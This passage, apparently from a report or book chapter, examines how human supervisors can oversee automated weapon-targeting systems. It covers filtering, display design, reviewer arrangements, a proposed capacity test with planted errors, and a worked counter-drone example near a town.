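Software can reduce the supervisor's load by discarding items before a person sees them. Suppose sensors around a base report 1,000 objects in an hour, 30 of which are hostile drones, and a filter discards 900 objects as birds or clutter. One supervisor now has 36 seconds for each remaining object instead of 3.6, which may make the job manageable. But if the filter discards three of the drones, even a perfect supervisor will miss them.

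A force can recheck a random sample of the discarded items, as it can with approved targets, but a sample of 50 from the 900 has only a 16 per cent chance of including any of the three drones. The checks therefore have to continue for weeks. They won't help with the attack in progress, but they can show that the filter needs changing.

Combining three radars' reports of one aircraft reduces the supervisor's work without hiding a target, unless the software combines two aircraft into one. Filtering out every recommendation below a certain confidence score is riskier, because it removes doubtful cases that a person might have judged well. The remaining errors have high confidence scores, and because they are rarer, the supervisor will probably miss a larger share of them.

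Ranking keeps every item but changes the order. The most valuable target usually comes first, which shows the supervisor which attack matters most but not which recommendation is likely to be wrong. Where a supervisor has time for only a few checks, it would make more sense to start with the items whose sources disagree or whose data are old. This depends on the machine being able to detect weaknesses in its own recommendations. The supervisor may never check the items at the bottom of the list, so what the machine does when the supervisor doesn't respond has to be acceptable for those items.

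### What the screen shows

A supervisor can question a label only if the display provides something to compare it with. Four kinds of information would have helped in the cases described earlier:

- Raw evidence, such as the video itself beside the label "armoured vehicle".
- Uncertainty. If a machine's scores are accurate, one in every 17 or so recommendations with a score of 94 per cent is wrong.
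- Age. A date on each source would have exposed the old database entry for the school at Minab, at least to someone who looked.
- Contrary signs, such as the steady climb of Iran Air Flight 655.

Experimental evidence supports showing supervisors how a system's confidence changes. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft, with advice from a computer aid. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate in the conditions of use, and a classifier can give a very high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

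Explaining the system to its supervisor is a less reliable remedy. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of person and machine. Also in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Puscas warns that in weapons too, displays meant to explain an AI system add complexity that can weaken human control.

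Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the system's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made answers much easier to check. For a weapon, outlining a gun barrel on the original image would make checking much easier, because the supervisor can see whether a barrel is there. A sentence stating that the vehicle's shape and movement match an enemy tank would instead give the supervisor another claim to verify.

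People agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend that designers add deliberate points of friction. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods in 2021, including having people decide before they saw the AI's advice. The methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A military that chooses displays by asking operators which they prefer may therefore reject the ones that best reduce over-reliance.

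None of these experiments on explanations used military reviewers or targets. They are a good reason to test a display with wrong recommendations before buying it, but a designer cannot use them to predict how many errors the display will help reviewers catch.

### Extra reviewers and adaptive automation

Adding people is the most obvious way to reduce each person's load. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule for robot crews by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

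people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The rule calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload (equipment the vehicle carries, such as a camera), and one safety officer. One drone with one camera would therefore need three people, and twenty such drones would need 41. In the OFFSET exercises, by contrast, a single commander directed more than 100 vehicles by giving group orders. The rule is more plausible for a few robots doing delicate work than for a swarm, but it is a useful reminder that someone has to watch the surroundings and the machine as well as the target.

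Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but it did not reduce the number of unflagged problems they missed.

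Two reviewers may also share one mistaken source. Suppose that a machine makes 100 errors, 20 of which come from a wrong database that every reviewer relies on. Nobody using that database can catch those 20, and each reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of the other 80:

| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 44 |
| Two reviewers using the same database | 27 |
| Three reviewers using the same database | 22 |
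| Two reviewers, one of whom has a separate source | 13 |

Giving the second reviewer a separate source prevents more errors than hiring a third reviewer. The check will take longer, and it may cost more because the source could be another aircraft or an interpreter on the telephone.

Some errors are visible only to people who look at many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues recommend adding reviewers who examine a system's performance over days or weeks and can have it redesigned or retrained. An analyst who sees forty misidentified tractors in a month can report a fault that a supervisor who sees only one may take for bad luck. But dividing the work can leave everyone assuming that someone else has the authority to stop an attack, so one named person at each post needs that authority.

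Rotation gives people a rest from monitoring, and Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break. It also brings in someone who has not followed events, so the two supervisors should overlap long enough for the first to brief the second. Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining rotation with training to recognize the signs of fatigue and regular practice of the skills that automation replaces.

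Adaptive automation changes the help a person gets as their workload or the situation changes. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested a version with 30 volunteers, each supervising six simulated drones. Each session contained 170 short reconnaissance or strike tasks, in which the volunteer looked for a target in a photograph and pressed one of two buttons. The adaptive system showed the time left for each task, turned red when five seconds or less remained, and used the volunteer's gaze and the state of the mission to recommend which drone to deal with next.

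| | Conventional system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. Two percentage points of 170 tasks is about three tasks. The volunteers got about 93 per cent of the tasks they completed right with either system, so the gain came from completing more tasks in time. Completing more tasks could matter in an attack, but it is not evidence that the system helped anyone catch a mistake, and the experiment included no wrong recommendations from the machine.

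The study's design also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the adaptive part of the system. The volunteers rated the colour change on the control screens as the most helpful feature, well above the gaze-based recommendations, and a colour change doesn't require measuring workload. Lim and colleagues say in one place that the order of the two sessions was random, but elsewhere describe the conventional system as coming first. If it always came first, practice could explain part of the improvement.

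A 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues suggests a different use of adaptive automation. People who took over an automated task for ten minutes were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. In quiet periods, an air-defence crew could similarly classify tracks themselves and then compare their answers with the machine's. The adaptation must not add work or change the controls during an engagement, when a supervisor has no time to work out what is different.

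### A test of supervision capacity

All these choices depend on how many items a supervisor can check on a particular system before errors start getting through. A force could measure this as follows:

1. Set the standard before the test, for example that supervisors must stop 80 per cent of wrong recommendations within the review window and reject no more than 10 per cent of sound ones.
2. Use the people who will do the job, with their normal training, equipment and length of watch.
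3. Plant known errors at the rate at which the machine really makes them. Most should look plausible, and supervisors should not know when to expect them.
4. Raise the load in steps, and vary the order on different days so that practice or tiredness does not distort the result.
5. Record the errors caught, the sound items rejected and the time each intervention took.
6. Set the permitted load below the point where performance declines or falls short of the standard, with a margin for bad days.
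7. Repeat the test after any change to the software, the display or the mission.

Invented results show how this would work for a machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time:

| Items per hour | Errors stopped in time | Sound items rejected | Typical time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 6% | 35 seconds |
| 40 | 84% | 6% | 38 seconds |
| 60 | 81% | 7% | 47 seconds |
| 80 | 62% | 5% | 66 seconds |
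| 100 | 38% | 3% | 88 seconds |

Supervisors meet the standard at rates of up to 60 items an hour, so a cautious force would permit 40. Overall accuracy would be a misleading guide here too, because it rises from 93.9 per cent at 20 items an hour to 96.4 per cent at 100.

The standard in step 1 is necessary because supervisors who caught 40 per cent of errors at every load would show no decline, and any number of items would seem acceptable. The lightest loads also need to be tested over full-length watches, since a person with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention.

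The main drawback of this test is the time it takes. At 40 items an hour and one error in 100, planting 100 errors takes 250 hours of supervision. If supervisors caught 80 of them, the true detection rate would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent, and that range ignores differences between people. Planting errors ten times as often would shorten the test but overstate the supervisors' performance, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Engineers could use the faster version to compare displays and the realistic error rate to set the limit.

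Parts of this procedure are established practice. Armed forces already test weapons before buying them, and Boulanin and colleagues describe user trials that show whether the planned human control works. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. No published standard for autonomous weapons requires setting a weapon's permitted load by the share of planted errors its supervisors catch, which is a proposal drawn from the research. The planted errors belong in a simulator or on a training feed that cannot fire the weapon, because a false track on a live weapon could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent.

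Test results also go out of date. If the system is an AI agent that stores information, this happens even without a software update. Richard and colleagues recommend giving uncertain evidence an expiry condition and making someone responsible for it. For instance, a capacity limit could lapse after six months, or as soon as the machine's error rate moves outside the range covered by the test.

### A counter-drone system near a town

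Suppose a military base has a system that destroys drones with small interceptors. A town begins two kilometres to the east, across open ground, and farmland lies to the west. The sensors detect objects five kilometres away, and an interceptor must hit a drone before it comes within one kilometre of the base. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers those four kilometres in 160 seconds. The software needs 20 seconds to classify an object, and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it, so the supervisor has 100 seconds to decide whether to launch.

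A check takes 20 seconds. The supervisor looks at the camera image and compares the track with the base's own flights and the civilian flights the town has reported. One supervisor can check five objects in 100 seconds, with no time to spare.

The designers can lengthen the review window by having the system launch interceptors immediately, with each one following its object until a supervisor approves the strike. If a strike takes five seconds after approval, the supervisor has 135 seconds to decide. An interceptor breaks off if it receives no approval. The base uses up more interceptors this way, and a jammed link would block approvals.

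With two supervisors, five objects are manageable and fifty are not:

| | Five objects | Fifty objects |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time needed | 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Checks two supervisors can finish in 135 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| Objects that nobody checks | None | 38 |
| Result if silence means hold fire | The base intercepts every object that a supervisor confirms as hostile | Up to 38 attackers reach the base |
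| Result if silence means strike | The same | The system destroys 38 objects that nobody has checked |

When there are five objects, the base should require a supervisor to approve each strike. If one of the objects is a television crew's drone from the town, a supervisor has time to notice and spare it. The two supervisors together need at most 60 seconds for the approvals, so they can use the remaining time to question a doubtful case.

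Checking all fifty in time would take nine supervisors. A five-second minimum would not solve the problem, and ARI's rule might not apply. It excludes defences against incoming munitions but covers attacks on platforms. An attack drone is arguably a munition and the television crew's drone is a platform, so whether the rule applied would depend on the classification the supervisor is trying to check.

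A better design would treat the two sides of the base differently. Suppose 40 of the objects approach over the farmland and ten over the town. Before the attack, the commander permits up to 45 automatic strikes over the farmland within a 30-minute period. The system may hit only objects that are less than three metres across and flying towards the base at more than 20 metres a second. These limits exclude paragliders, which are too slow, and light aircraft, which are too large. The system might still destroy a farmer's drone, but nobody would be on board.

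A supervisor must approve the interception of any object over the town. Each of the two supervisors can check five objects in 100 seconds, the time the objects take to reach the open ground between the town and the base. The interceptors can strike them there, so most of the wreckage should fall outside the town. The farmland needs a warning and an exclusion zone because 40 interceptions will scatter debris over it.

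This arrangement works only if a supervisor can make five good checks in a row under attack. If the capacity test showed that people began to miss errors after four, the base would need a third supervisor. An enemy who learned the rules could also send all 50 drones over the town. The supervisors could check only 12, and the commander would have to choose between letting the other 38 through and striking them unchecked. The commander should make that choice before the attack, when there is time to consider how well the base's shelters would protect its people and what a mistake could do to the town.
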